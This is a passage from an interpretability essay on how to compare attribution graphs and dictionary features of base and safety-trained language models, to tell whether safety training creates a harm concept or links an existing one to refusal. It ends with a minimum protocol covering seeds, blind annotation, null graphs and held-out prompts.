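Comparing a model's maps before and after safety training could show whether training creates the concept of a harmful request or mainly connects an existing concept to refusal. The harm node should be new in the first case, while in the second it should already be in the base model's map and its edge to refusal should be new or stronger after training.

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides one method for such comparisons, developed for a different kind of training. It studies models that learn first to predict the next token and then to fill in hidden ones. It compares the 1,000 most influential edges before and after the second stage, using identical prompts. If the two sets share 500 edges, their Jaccard overlap is 500/1,500, or 0.33. The nodes are components of the model, so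 the method doesn't need a dictionary.

The same study summarises the depth of a graph by its centre of gravity, the average layer weighted by influence:

$$\text{CoG} = \frac{\sum_l l\, s_l}{\sum_l s_l},$$

where $s_l$ is the total influence at layer $l$. A shift towards later layers would fit the idea that safety training adds a refusal step near the output. As with the average layers that Goel and colleagues computed, though, the centre can hide a split between early and late layers.

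*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares models more directly, using features that describe the difference between a base model and a version fine-tuned for reasoning. The attribution graph contains only these features, the input tokens and the output, and shows how they interact through the base model. Graphs for the word "Wait", which the model writes when it begins to reconsider an answer, suggest that fine-tuning reused representations already in the base model. A similar graph for refusals could show whether the new features take input from an existing harm concept.

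These results don't cover safety training itself, for which the evidence is more indirect. For example, Anthropic found only a small number of refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text, but refusals are probably rare in that text anyway.

Training separate SAEs on the base and chat models would reintroduce differences caused by the random seed. Using the base model's SAE for both avoids this, but it may miss features that safety training added. A crosscoder trained on both models could show whether a feature is strong in only one of them, but its results can also vary with the seed.

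Prompt format can also affect the comparison. The last tokens of the chat template seem to matter for refusal, but a base model may never have learned what they mean. Its map could lack a refusal node just because the format is unfamiliar.

As a further control, researchers could map two models that differ in safety but had the same amount of training, which would separate the effects of safety training from those of training in general. Li and colleagues fine-tuned such models from Llama 3 8B, using equal amounts of filtered or randomly chosen data. In one comparison, the model trained on filtered data gave 83 harmful replies on MultiJail, and the model trained on random data gave 794.

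### A minimum protocol

Before claiming that two models represent harm differently, researchers should at least take the following steps:

1. Train several dictionaries with different seeds for each model, using the same type, size and amount of training. Report how often each node and edge recurs within a model before comparing models.
2. Define the concepts before looking at either map. The annotator should not know which model a feature comes from, should be free to choose "none of these", and should label some features twice.
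3. Compute the same comparison for null graphs, including shuffled features and randomly rotated vectors. Li's rotated graphs scored 0.13, so zero is not always the right baseline.
4. Choose the thresholds on one set of prompts and test the difference on another. Both sets should include harmless requests on the same topics, and prompts in other languages should not all be translations from one.

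Li's score works in this protocol only when both dictionaries describe the same model, because its derivation assumes that they share an activation space and Jacobian. For different models, researchers can instead compare the edges between the predefined concepts.

Comparing maps from a handful of seeds can reveal only large differences. Suppose an edge from "harmful request" to refusal appears in four of five maps of a chat model and in one of five maps of its base model. If the edge were equally common in both, a split at least this uneven would occur about 21 per cent of the time. A split of five against none would occur 0.8 per cent of the time.
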